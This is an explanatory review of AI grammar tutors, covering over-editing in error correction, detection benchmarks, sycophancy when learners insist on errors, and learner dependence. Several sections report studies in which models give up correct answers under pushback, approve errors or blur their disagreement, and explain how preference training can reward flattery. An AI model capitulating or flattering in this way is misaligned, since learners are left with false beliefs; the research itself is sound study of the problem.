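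The scores also depend on the human corrections. Staruch and colleagues found faulty corrections in at least 5% of the sentences in one part of BEA-2019, mostly because the correctors had overlooked errors. When a model fixes an overlooked error, the fix counts as a false positive. In the sentence about the semester, many teachers would welcome *the beach*, but the human corrector left *beach* alone and changed *get away from* to *get over*, which other teachers might dispute. False positives also include bad repairs of real errors. A precision of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a tutor's changes are false corrections. The score also treats a superfluous comma the same as a reversed meaning.

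### Fine-tuning for minimal edits

Developers of earlier correction programs often removed correct sentences from the training data because their programs changed too little. Staruch and colleagues instead added correct sentences to the training data for Gemma 2, an open Google model from 2024. From a training pair such as *Alice have a cat* and *Alice has a cat*, they made a second pair in which *Alice has a cat* stays unchanged.

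When trained only on faulty sentences, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 58.8% on the BEA-2019 development set, which contains 4,384 sentences. With the original mix, in which about two thirds of the sentences were faulty, precision rose to 69.0% and recall fell only slightly, to 57.1%. Adding the extra pairs reduced the faulty share to about 40%. Precision then rose another 2.4 points, to 71.4%, but recall fell 3.7 points, to 53.4%.

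In another experiment, the team used only correct sentences in the last stage of training. They could then control how readily the model made corrections by adjusting the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. Going from the lowest rate they tried to the highest raised precision from 65.9% to 79.7% but cut recall from 58.2% to 24.8%, so the model missed three quarters of the errors. A rate in between worked best. On the separate BEA-2019 test set, where scores tend to be higher, that rate gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 a precision of 82.3%, a recall of 67.0% and an F0.5 of 78.7, a record for a single model.

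This kind of training may not need much data. *When Less is More*, a post from CASS, a corpus linguistics center at Lancaster University, describes an experiment by Sumner and Dillon (2026) with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 1,000 short English essays by Korean writers. They compared fine-tuning with careful prompts that told GPT-4o to fix only clear errors, avoid synonyms and preserve the meaning. Fine-tuning worked far better, because without it GPT-4o kept going back to rewriting, whatever the prompt. About 500 examples gave most of the benefit, few enough for a teacher or small department to prepare. The post gives no figures for missed errors, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model left more of them uncorrected.

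### Rules and batches

Most learners use a chatbot as it comes, and many schools and small companies can't train their own model. Karpo and Chernodub therefore tested what prompting alone can achieve. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, their makers' strongest models when the study began.

The plainest prompt asked the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. With this prompt, all seven models caught many errors but also made many needless edits. A second prompt required minimal, precise edits and banned paraphrase. It raised F0.5 for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which changed little, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt restored part of the lost recall for six of the seven models.

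The study also tested a list of the 25 categories of error that models were allowed to correct, such as wrong articles and faulty punctuation. Adding this list to the examples helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro but made the other models slightly worse. An explicit rule seems to work only if the model is strong enough to apply it.

A more surprising gain came from batching, which means sending several sentences in one request. Karpo and Chernodub had introduced it to save time and money, but most models also edited less when they received more sentences at once. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time, 43% in batches of 15 and 51% in batches of 120. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 44% to 81%. Some of this drop in editing came from missing real errors. Staruch and colleagues found errors in about two thirds of these sentences, so with the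 largest batches Gemini 3.1-Pro must have left about a quarter of the faulty sentences unchanged, and Qwen3-8B about seven in ten.

Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model has limited attention to spread over its input, so when given many sentences it detects only clear errors. They have not tested this explanation. If the effect carries over to ordinary use, learners who paste in one sentence at a time will get the most over-editing. The effect may not carry over to whole essays, because the experiment used numbered lists of unrelated sentences.

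Finally, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 refine the prompts one rule at a time, and kept a new rule only if F0.5 rose. The prompt for the Gemini models ended up with a plain-language list of what to fix and what to leave alone. With this prompt and batches of 15, Gemini 3.1-Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3 and a precision of 82.3% on the test set, compared with a precision of 53.3% with the plain prompt. The published scores imply that recall fell from about 74% to 66%. In a text with 20 errors, the model would make about 13 correct edits and 3 unmatched ones, instead of about 15 correct and 13 unmatched. This trade-off seems worthwhile, since the model would miss two more errors but make ten fewer doubtful changes.

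This result nearly equals the fine-tuned Gemma 2's, so the Lancaster finding that prompts can't restrain a model doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4o is older than the models in the later study, and Karpo and Chernodub's procedure tried about a hundred candidate prompts for each model it tuned on. A learner who types "correct this" gets results closer to those of the plain prompt. The researchers also ran each test only once and acknowledge that the commercial models may have seen some of the public data in training.

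### Voting over edits

Goto and colleagues filtered the model's output rather than changing the model or prompt. They had a model correct each sentence eight times, with the temperature high enough for the versions to differ. A program then counted how many versions contained each edit and kept only the edits that reached a threshold. Necessary corrections should recur more often than rewrites, because there is usually one obvious way to repair *the semester start* but many ways to polish the rest of the sentence. When the researchers required an edit to appear in at least seven of the eight versions, the only edit kept in that sentence was *starts*.

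The researchers confirmed that edits with more votes were more often correct, which suggests that agreement could also indicate how confident a tutor should sound. But a high vote threshold also removes some correct edits. For Qwen3-8B, voting raised precision from 54.8% to 73.8% and lowered recall from 62.9% to 53.7%. Voting also requires eight answers for every sentence instead of one.

The table lists these gains and losses by method. They come from different models and test sets, so they don't show which methods are better.

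| Method | Model | BEA-2019 data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding correct sentences to training | Gemma 2 9B | Development | 60.7 → 71.4 | 58.8 → 53.4 |
| Asking for minimal edits | Qwen3-8B | Development | 45.3 → 56.4 | 46.9 → 27.6 |
| Sending 15 sentences at once | Gemini 3.1-Pro | Development | 59.0 → 63.0 | 52.5 → 45.2 |
| Tuned prompt with batching | Gemini 3.1-Pro | Test | 53.3 → 82.3 | about 74 → 66 |
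| Voting over eight versions | Qwen3-8B | Test | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 |

Every method in the table lost some valid corrections along with the needless ones. A restrained tutor therefore misses more errors, even when it isn't trying to please the learner. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* tries to avoid this loss by making a large model over-edit to catch as many errors as possible, then fixing the excess edits in a second step. The method achieved the highest recall among comparable fine-tuned models.

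### Advanced writers and other languages

Over-editing is worst in text that contains few errors. Goto and colleagues also tested voting on a collection of such text from English websites. Without voting, Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 19.8%, meaning that about four in five of its edits did not match the human corrections. Requiring all eight versions to agree raised precision to 37.9% but cut recall from 61.5% to 33.1%. An advanced learner's essay is probably closer to this text than to a beginner's homework, so advanced learners have more reason than beginners to question a small model's corrections.

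Results for other languages are generally weaker and less consistent. In Goto and colleagues' German tests, voting lowered F0.5 for all three models. For Gemma 3 12B, precision hardly changed while recall fell from 53.9% to 39.6%. The researchers suspect that voting works poorly on texts that need heavy correction, as the German ones did. But voting helped with Czech texts that needed almost as much, so this can't be the whole explanation.

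Choosing better worked examples can also reduce needless edits. *Encode Errors* (2026) describes a method that selects examples for each prompt using the model's internal representations. For Romanian, Llama 3.1 8B made 1,153 needless edits with this method, compared with 1,603 with the best alternative, and recall changed little. For Estonian, however, Qwen2.5-14B's precision rose only from 6.5% with random examples to 9.0% with the method, and its recall fell from 18.1% to 14.2%.

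In the Arabic study described earlier, *Evaluating large language models' Arabic grammar error corrections and explanations*, precision after fine-tuning was 45% for GPT-4o, 29% for Llama and 25% for Gemini. Even for GPT-4o, more than half of the edits had no match in the reference. The English scores above are therefore a poor guide to how a tutor will treat sentences in Arabic or Estonian.

### Learning from corrections and rewrites

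All this work assumes that learners are better off with minimal edits, but not all learners would agree. An L2 speaker writing to a client wants to sound natural as well as correct. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), a study of Japanese pupils who used a writing chatbot in their English lessons, notes that fluent rewriting can help with this but may lose the learner's own structure. In *Feedback on EFL Learners' Writing*, 14 adults with low or intermediate English responded more positively to full rewrites than to corrections.

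CASS gives the usual argument against teaching by rewriting. If a learner writes *I enjoy to watch movies* and gets back a polished sentence with a different structure, the correction is lost among the other changes. According to Richard Schmidt's noticing hypothesis, learners tend to acquire a form when they consciously notice it, and a small correction makes the form easier to notice. Here the learner needs to see that *enjoy* takes *watching*, and *I enjoy watching movies* shows this better than *I'm a huge film fan* does.

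Researchers were comparing corrections with rewrites as feedback well before chatbots. Sachs and Polio (2007), in *Learners' Uses of Two Types of Written Feedback*, ran two experiments, with 15 and 54 learners of English. The learners wrote a text, compared it with either a corrected or a rewritten version, and then revised it. In both experiments, revisions were significantly more accurate after corrections than after rewrites.

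*The Differential Effect of Two Types of Direct Written Corrective Feedback* (Santos, López-Serrano and Manchón, 2010) compared rewrites with corrections in a small study of eight Spanish pupils aged 15 and 16. The pupils wrote one story in pairs and received a rewrite of it, then wrote another and received corrections. They had up to 50 minutes to list every change in a table and note the type of error, and they found all the changes with both kinds of feedback. Two days later, when they revised the stories individually, they correctly used an average of 83% of the corrections but only 64% of the changes in the rewrites.

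In this study, rewrites were less effective even though the pupils noticed every change. Noticing may matter more in everyday use, where nobody asks chatbot users to fill in a table. The pupils also practised for one session before receiving corrections, which may have inflated the difference.

The rewrites compare better with the corrections by the number of changes pupils used than by the percentage. The rewrites contained nearly twice as many changes, and the eight pupils together used 67 of them, compared with 46 from the corrections. However, most of what they took from the rewrites was vocabulary and ways of linking sentences. For grammar and spelling, they used 13 changes from the rewrites and 26 from the corrections. The pupils preferred corrections, which they found easier to spot and use, but all of them thought rewrites could greatly improve their English.

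Other evidence supports this division. Kim and Bowles (2019), in *How Deeply Do Second Language Learners Process Written Corrective Feedback?*, asked 22 adult learners to think aloud as they compared their essays with each kind of feedback. With rewrites, the learners thought more deeply about sentence- and paragraph-level problems but overlooked surface errors, while with corrections they did the reverse.

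*Direct vs. Reformulation Feedback through ChatGPT on EFL Learners’ Writings* (2025) is the closest test of a chatbot. In it, 27 university students revised a text right after ChatGPT's feedback and again two weeks later without help. Rewrites improved content and organization more than corrections did, and content and vocabulary were still improving at the second revision. Neither kind of feedback significantly improved grammatical accuracy. This weakens the claim that minimal corrections from a chatbot teach grammar, though a study of 27 students could miss a moderate effect. The gains from rewrites are also uncertain, because students revising the same text may just remember ChatGPT's ideas and phrases.

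The evidence moderately favors minimal corrections for learners who want to improve their grammar, and somewhat supports rewrites for vocabulary and organization. Most of it comes from learners revising a text they had already seen corrected, so it is weak evidence of whether they would avoid the same errors in new writing. A tutor can offer both kinds of help if it keeps them separate. It could correct *start* to *starts*, then offer *can't tear themselves away from the beach* as a more natural phrase, without calling the learner's wording an error.

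## Accepting the learner's errors

Suppose a Spanish speaker writes *My teacher explained me the rule*, copying the Spanish *me explicó la regla*. In standard English, this would be *explained the rule to me*. If the tutor answers "How helpful! What was the rule?", it has missed the error, and the learner will probably assume that the sentence was fine.

Language models accept learners' errors for three main reasons. The model may not detect the mistake. It may be able to detect the mistake but continue the conversation without correcting it, as human teachers often do on purpose. Or it may capitulate, withdrawing a valid correction because the learner objects ("I'm sure that's how you say it") without offering new evidence.

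A tutor that accepts a learner's error is sycophantic only if it sacrifices accuracy to agree with the learner. It may drop a valid correction when the learner objects. It may also call *explained me* correct from the start because the learner sounded sure of it. A model that can't detect the error lacks knowledge, and a tutor that lets an error pass in conversation may be teaching well.

### Asking a neutral question first

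A tester can separate these causes by asking the model in a new conversation whether the sentence is correct in standard British English, with no hint of what the learner believes. If the model calls *explained me* correct, it doesn't detect the error, so its later approval of the sentence isn't evidence of sycophancy. If the model flags the error, the tester can put the same sentence into a lesson and see how its response changes.

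| Answer to the neutral question | What happens in the lesson | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the sentence correct | The error passes | Not detected |
| Flags the error | The error passes during a chat, but the tutor flags it when the learner asks | Kept the conversation going |
| Flags the error | The tutor approves the sentence once the learner claims it is right | Sycophancy |
| Flags the error | The tutor corrects the sentence, then backs down when the learner objects | Capitulation, a form of sycophancy |

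The tester needs to ask the neutral question several times because the same model can give different answers. If it flags *explained me* only half the time, a later approval may be due to chance. The question also directs the model's attention to grammar, so the model may detect more errors when answering it than while playing a landlord.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies this approach to general knowledge. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large test of school, college and professional subjects. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly even with the options swapped, then stated a wrong opinion to the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 32.8% of these questions. When the researchers pushed back without giving a reason, Llama changed 38.6% of its answers and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3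 changed 10.7%.

### Detection in thirty languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages, from English and Spanish to Kinyarwanda and Fijian. Each language had 100 sentences, 50 with an error and 50 without. The test gave the models one sentence at a time and asked, in neutral wording, whether it had any grammar or spelling issues.

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four outcomes of a correction decision. Here TP is the number of faulty sentences flagged, FN the faulty sentences passed, FP the sound sentences flagged and TN the sound sentences passed:

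MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means that every answer is the wrong way round. Suppose a tutor flags 20 of 50 faulty sentences and 5 of 50 sound ones. Then TP = 20, FN = 30, FP = 5 and TN = 45, so

MCC = (20 × 45 − 5 × 30) / √(25 × 50 × 50 × 75) = 750 / 2,165 ≈ 0.35

This tutor gets 65 of the 100 sentences right, but it misses most of the errors.

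The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of only 0.36. That is almost the same as the imaginary tutor's, but they made a different mix of errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the incorrect sentences and 42% of the correct ones. The MCC alone therefore doesn't show whether a tutor is too lenient or too strict.

The other models did worse. Even at their best settings, 29 of the 53 scored at or below chance. On average, models flagged 44% of the incorrect sentences and 46% of the correct ones. They missed about 1.2 errors for every false alarm, a modest lean toward acceptance, but the two leading models had more false alarms than missed errors.

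The researchers chose these sentences to be hard for models, so the low scores don't mean that tutors miss half of an ordinary learner's errors. Three professional linguists for each language wrote candidates, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, got it wrong. After the linguists checked one another's sentences, the team kept the hardest ones. On a sample of sentences not selected for difficulty, models that scored near chance on the main test reached 0.68 to 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.94, and GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 0.18 to 0.90.

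One of the published hard sentences, in Czech, uses the dative *těmto zbytečným chybám* ("these unnecessary mistakes") after the verb *vyvarovat se* ("to avoid"), which takes the genitive. The dative would be correct after the similar verb *vyhnout se*. Three of the five models accepted the error. Many of the test sentences contain mistakes that native speakers also make, and Burkert and colleagues suggest that models accept such mistakes because they are common in the training text.

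Learners may also get different verdicts on different days. Across three runs of each test at the models' default temperature, a model's best and worst accuracy in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points. Letting a model reason before it answered helped in most cases, but not dependably. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 with a lot of it, while reasoning lowered Mistral Small 4's score by 0.28.

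### Common errors and unsuitable wording

Models do far better on common learner errors. Fifteen of the twenty sentences in Šekrst and Kovačić's test contained a total of 39 such errors, in agreement, articles, tense and the like. Each of the six models corrected at least 38 of them. The other five sentences were grammatical but used everyday phrases where a biotechnologist would use a technical term.

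| Model | Grammar errors corrected | Unsuitable terms detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 79% |

One of these sentences described what makes tomatoes red as a *fat-liking colored substance*. GPT-4o made small stylistic changes but kept the phrase, so a student would have no reason to suspect that a specialist would write *fat-soluble pigment*. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the everyday terms and explained why each was unsuitable in scientific writing.

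GPT-4o had the knowledge to do the same. It detected 4 of 18 unsuitable terms at first, and 17 once the prompt named the discipline, topic and register. The neutral question therefore has to state the target norm too. Learners may not be able to state it, though. An experienced teacher wrote the successful prompt, and a student who doesn't know that biotechnologists have their own word for something may not think to ask for it.

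Five such sentences are too few to rank the models reliably, but the contrast with grammar is large enough to take seriously and appeared in all six models. A learner who has seen a tutor fix every missing article could easily assume that any vocabulary it leaves uncorrected is right.

### Why models over-edit and under-flag

The same kinds of models that accept errors in M-GATE make many needless changes when asked to correct a text. Their preference for common wordings leads them to rewrite acceptable but unusual phrases, and it may also lead them to leave common errors alone. For example, many people write *It is important that he goes*, but the formal American English that M-GATE uses as its norm requires *he go*.

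Whether a model accepts a learner's error also depends on the task. A request to correct a text implies that it contains errors, but when a learner asks only whether anything is wrong, the model can easily answer "no" if the sentence reads smoothly. In a conversation, the learner may not ask for correction at all.

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) showed how much the prompt matters by testing one model with different prompts on the same learner answers. The test used 306 short answers that Uruguayan children aged 9 to 11 wrote in English exams, 215 of which contained errors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, played a teacher who responds to each answer and asks another question. The researchers judged by hand whether each response corrected the child, openly or through a recast.

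| Instruction about correction | Faulty answers corrected | Sound answers "corrected" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 8% |
| Use recasting | 95% | 70% |
| Use recasting, with a long definition of it | 99.5% | 90% |

Without an instruction, the model accepted 53% of the faulty answers. With the full definition, it missed only one of the 215, but it also reworded nearly every correct answer. For example, when a child had written *she's 14 years old*, it replied *She's fourteen years old*. That change is harmless in itself, but it could mislead a child who expects rewording to signal a mistake.

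The prompts changed how often the model corrected answers but did not make it better at distinguishing incorrect answers from correct ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.38 with no instruction, 0.34 with the name of the technique and 0.24 with the definition. A clearer instruction may therefore be enough for a tutor that misses errors, but it is likely to make a weak model produce more false corrections.

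### Letting errors pass in conversation

A learner telling a story about a lost passport may want to finish it, and a tutor that interrupts to correct every missing article leaves little chance to practise conversation. Teachers therefore correct some errors later and ignore others. A tutor that does this deliberately is not being sycophantic, but the learner may still assume that the uncorrected sentences were right.

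A recast is meant to correct a learner's error without interrupting, but its wording can hide the correction. *Practicing a Second Language Without Fear* (2025) describes a mixed-reality program in which learners talk with a group of AI characters. Its prompt instructs the characters to be supportive and to correct errors "when appropriate". In the prompt's example of a recast, the learner says *He go to school* and the character answers *Yes, he goes to school every day*. The *yes* confirms the content, but a learner could easily hear it as approval of the grammar. Lyster and Ranta found that learners often failed to respond even to recasts from human teachers.

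Chatbots don't always put the flow of conversation ahead of correction. Huang and Hu's *From Form-Focused Corrections to Learner-Initiated Tasks* analyzed role-plays in which ten Chinese university students practised spoken English with ChatGPT and received feedback afterwards. ChatGPT concentrated on correcting form, while the students cared more about meaning and topics. How often a tutor interrupts probably depends a good deal on the design of the exercise.

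*LLMersion* (2026), a program for learning languages at home, separates the tutor's reply from the correction so that the conversation can continue and the learner still sees the error. When the learner speaks, one process writes the reply while another prepares a card with the corrected sentence and a one-sentence rule in the learner's first language.

When a voice tutor corrects speech from an automatic transcript rather than the recording, it can miss errors that the transcript leaves out. If the learner says *he go* and the speech recognizer writes *he goes*, the error disappears before the grammar check begins. Asking the model neutrally whether *he go* is correct would not reveal this cause, because the model might detect the error in writing. A tester needs to compare the transcript with what the learner said.

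### How training can reward agreement

Many researchers trace sycophancy to training on human preferences. In the usual procedure, raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

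Suppose a learner insists that *explained me* is correct, and raters compare two replies, one that politely disagrees and one that praises the learner's instinct. Raters who know the rule will choose the first, but some of the others may choose the second because it sounds more helpful. If raters choose the second in 60% of comparisons, the standard Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4.

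That small advantage can grow in training. If training fully optimizes the usual objective, it multiplies the odds of the approving reply by (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β), where β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behavior. With β at 0.1, a common setting in one widely used method, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. Real training departs from this calculation because the reward model also learns from comparisons in which accuracy wins. Even so, a mild preference for flattery among raters can produce a model that flatters often.

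Some evidence suggests that people do like being agreed with. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reviews research in which people widely value truthfulness in principle but can still favor agreement when they judge particular answers. In a study reported by TechCentral.ie, users rated flattering AI systems as more trustworthy and helpful, and were more willing to use them again. That gives companies a commercial reason to keep the behavior. The pressure can also produce an obvious failure. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after it made the model too agreeable.

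Preference training may not be the whole cause, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and others had gone through later stages of training. The researchers added a claim such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and measured how much it moved the model's probabilities:

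gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The model can switch to the learner's suggested answer only if the suggestion pushes the model toward it by at least the original gap between the two answers, measured as the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the gap is about 2.1, so a push of 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged. The same push would overturn an answer held at 50% against 30%, where the gap is only 0.5. The number of changed answers therefore depends on both how much weight a model gives the learner's claim and how confident it was beforehand.

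Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model's answers, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. But base models largely kept their answers after a plain objection ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), while every version with later training gave them up more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as doubtful ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would keep its firm answers more often than its doubtful ones.

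These results help reconcile the two accounts. Deference to a stated belief seems to begin with learning from text, where assertions are often informative, while capitulation seems to come mostly from later training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) supports the first point. It treats sycophancy on factual questions as giving the user's unsupported claim too much weight as information. When a seemingly reliable source in the same prompt contradicted the user, models more often agreed with the source. A tutor that can consult a grammar reference might therefore be less likely to accept a confident learner's errors, but neither study tested corrections of learner language.

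### When the learner suggests an answer

Students often include a guess in their question, as in "Is it *explained me*?" In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured the effect of such guesses on five models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, using 14,042 MMLU questions. A control prompt asked only for the right answer, and four others added a student's guess or a choice between two options.

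The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by almost as much when the student mentioned the right one. In 18.8% of cases, it switched to an option the student had mentioned. Two full-sized models switched less often, GPT-4.1 in 6.2% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 4.4%. Arvin notes that OpenAI sometimes served smaller models to people without a subscription.

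Such a tutor helps most the students who need it least, because it confirms correct forms that learners half remember but also reinforces their false beliefs. MMLU covers subjects such as history, law and mathematics, so these rates don't show how often a language tutor would approve a wrong verb form.

Telling the model that the learner is a beginner may not make it accept fewer errors. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. When users described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced, the rate for any one model changed by no more than 4.4 percentage points. This test also used general questions.

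A user's earlier mistakes in a conversation can affect a model's answers even when the user doesn't defend them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then again after discussing the task with GPT-4o. Each additional wrong item in a participant's first ranking was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's recommendations, and participants did worse when the advice repeated more of their own mistakes.

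The researchers also trained some participants to leave assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. GPT-4o was less likely to repeat these participants' wrong items in the same positions than those of a group trained in general prompting skills. The training did not reduce the overall share of wrong items that GPT-4o carried over.

Koyuturk and colleagues point out that this may happen without any tendency to please the user. A model continues the text in front of it, so words already in the conversation become more likely to reappear. The same thing could happen in a long language lesson where a learner has written *explained me* five times. A tester could check by asking the neutral question both at the end of that lesson and in a new conversation. If the model flags the error only in the new conversation, the earlier text has changed its answer, even though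 the learner never argued for the phrase.

### Capitulation under pressure

The clearest figures on tutors that back down come from EduFrameTrap, a benchmark by Kasneci and Kasneci. It covers mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Each test is a conversation with four turns:

1. The student states a misconception.
2. The tutor responds.
3. The student presses the tutor to agree.
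4. The tutor responds again, and the researchers score this reply.

The student applies one of three kinds of pressure. In a context switch, the student defends the mistake with advanced terms that don't belong in an introductory lesson. In an authority appeal, the student cites notes, a textbook or a teacher. In a social appeal, the student asks the tutor to spare their feelings. Each kind has three versions, which differ in how sure the student sounds.

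EduFrameTrap contains no language questions, but all three could easily come up in a language lesson. A learner could argue that *explain* can take two objects, like *give*, say that a textbook uses *explained me*, or write "Please don't tell me it's wrong, I worked on this all evening."

The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The tutors gave in to pressure in 14.1% of 4,529 scored replies. The two models had almost the same overall rate but were vulnerable to different kinds of pressure.

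| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Context switch | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Social | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to context switches in 27% of cases when the student sounded least confident, compared with 12% and 14% at the two higher levels of confidence. A tutor that resists an insistent student may therefore still give way to one who tentatively brings in an impressive term.

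The 14.1% figure could be too low or too high. It is probably too low because automated judges did most of the scoring, and a human check of replies that both judges had passed found capitulation in about one in ten. It could be too high because the score depends only on the tutor's second reply, so it can include tutors whose first reply was already wrong. Those tutors did not know the right correction, so they had none to withdraw. The students in the test are also scripted, and real ones may press harder or not at all.

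No published test appears to measure how often a tutor withdraws a valid correction of a learner's sentence. M-GATE and the study of Uruguayan pupils' answers measure detection and correction, but no learner objects in either. The rates from science and mathematics may not carry over, because usage varies and a language tutor can nearly always back down by replying that some speakers do say it that way. That reply is sometimes true and sometimes just an excuse to agree with the learner.

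A language test would need sentences that the tutor corrects properly when asked neutrally, and learners who object to those corrections for no good reason. It would also need cases in which the learner is right, such as when the learner cites a teacher's rule for the variety being taught. Otherwise, a tutor could get a perfect score by never changing its answer. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* includes both kinds of case in a general multiple-choice test, which measures whether models accept right suggestions and resist wrong ones.

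### Softening corrections to protect motivation

Kasneci and Kasneci consider the objection that backing down can be good for the learner. Strong correction makes some learners less engaged or less persistent, and feedback can harm performance. A tutor that softens or withdraws a correction may be making a reasonable trade between accuracy and motivation.

Language teachers have particular reason to accept some errors, because many people feel anxious when they speak a second language, and nobody becomes fluent without speaking it badly for a while. A learner who says *explained me* for another year but keeps practising will probably be better off than one who gives up after a week of corrections.

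The researchers reply that a tutor can be warm, cautious or tactful without being sycophantic. They think a tutor fails when it endorses or seriously blurs a misconception because the student has pressed for agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) draws a similar distinction between engaging with a person's view and deferring to it. A tutor could credit the learner with a sensible guess and still correct it by answering, "I see why you'd expect *explained me*, because *told me* works that way. With *explain*, English needs *to me*."

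This answers the objection well when the learner has asked whether a sentence is right. Calling an incorrect sentence correct would give the learner a false belief, and the tutor can be kind without doing that. The objection is stronger in free conversation, where the tutor can let a small error pass without saying anything false. There, the motivational argument supports choosing which errors to correct and when, but not calling them correct.

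Softening a correction can also make it hard to find. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to false factual claims in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In all five languages, the models tended to obscure their disagreement with affirmative phrases and indirect wording, and their phrasing was related to how well they corrected people's beliefs. Learners reading the reply in their L2 may be especially likely to notice the praise but miss the correction.

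Learners may also want more correction than their teachers suppose. Renate Schulz (2001) surveyed students and teachers in the United States and Colombia and found that students in both countries were much keener than teachers to have spoken errors corrected. Such surveys show what students want, which may differ from what keeps them studying. EduFrameTrap scores replies to imaginary students, so it doesn't measure learning or persistence either. To test the trade-off directly, researchers would have to vary how gently a tutor corrects real learners, then track the learners' accuracy and how long they keep studying.

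## Dependence on the tutor

A learner can end up worse off even with a tutor that never makes a mistake. Suppose an Italian engineer writes every English email with a chatbot for a year. The emails are excellent, but they don't show whether the engineer can write one alone.

Dependence is reliance on a tutor that leaves a learner less able to work without it than other practice would have. To measure it, researchers need two similar groups of learners who practise in different ways and then take the same test without help:

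dependence = unaided score after other practice − unaided score after practice with the tutor

Suppose one group practises writing with a chatbot and another with a dictionary and a textbook:

| | Score during practice | Unaided score a month later |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot group** | 85 | 62 |
| **Textbook group** | 70 | 68 |

The chatbot group scored 23 points lower without the chatbot, but that drop mainly reflects how much the chatbot was helping. The measure of dependence is the 6-point gap on the unaided test, where the chatbot group scored 62 and the textbook group scored 68. If the textbook group had scored 55, the chatbot group would have learned more, even with the same 23-point drop.

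The effect of using a chatbot also depends on what the learner would do without it. Switching to a chatbot may hurt someone who gives up lessons with a good teacher, but may help someone who would otherwise have stopped studying. If a chatbot halves the time an exercise takes, learners who do the same number of exercises get half as much practice.

### Use, trust and attachment

People also use "dependence" to mean other things, probably most often frequent use. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, surveyed 776 adults online in February 2025 and found that 88% used language models for learning. That figure doesn't measure what those people can do without the models. A learner who talks to a chatbot in Spanish every evening may speak better Spanish as a result.

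*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) follows earlier research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior. For example, a student with a deadline may paste in a chatbot's paragraph without trusting it much.

Reliance can also be justified, as when a learner accepts a correction because it is right, and may remember the correct form next time. Emotional attachment is different from reliance, though some questionnaires on "AI dependence" include items on it, along with loss of control. A learner can grow fond of a chatbot that plays a Parisian baker and still learn a lot of French from it.

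### How help could reduce learning

Learners may come to depend on a tutor that supplies a word whenever they hesitate, because they miss the recall practice that would help them remember it. Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger (2008) had students learn 40 Swahili words with their English translations. A week later, students who had kept practising recall of every word remembered about 80% of them. Students who had stopped practising recall of each word after getting it right once remembered only about 35%, even if they had kept studying those words.

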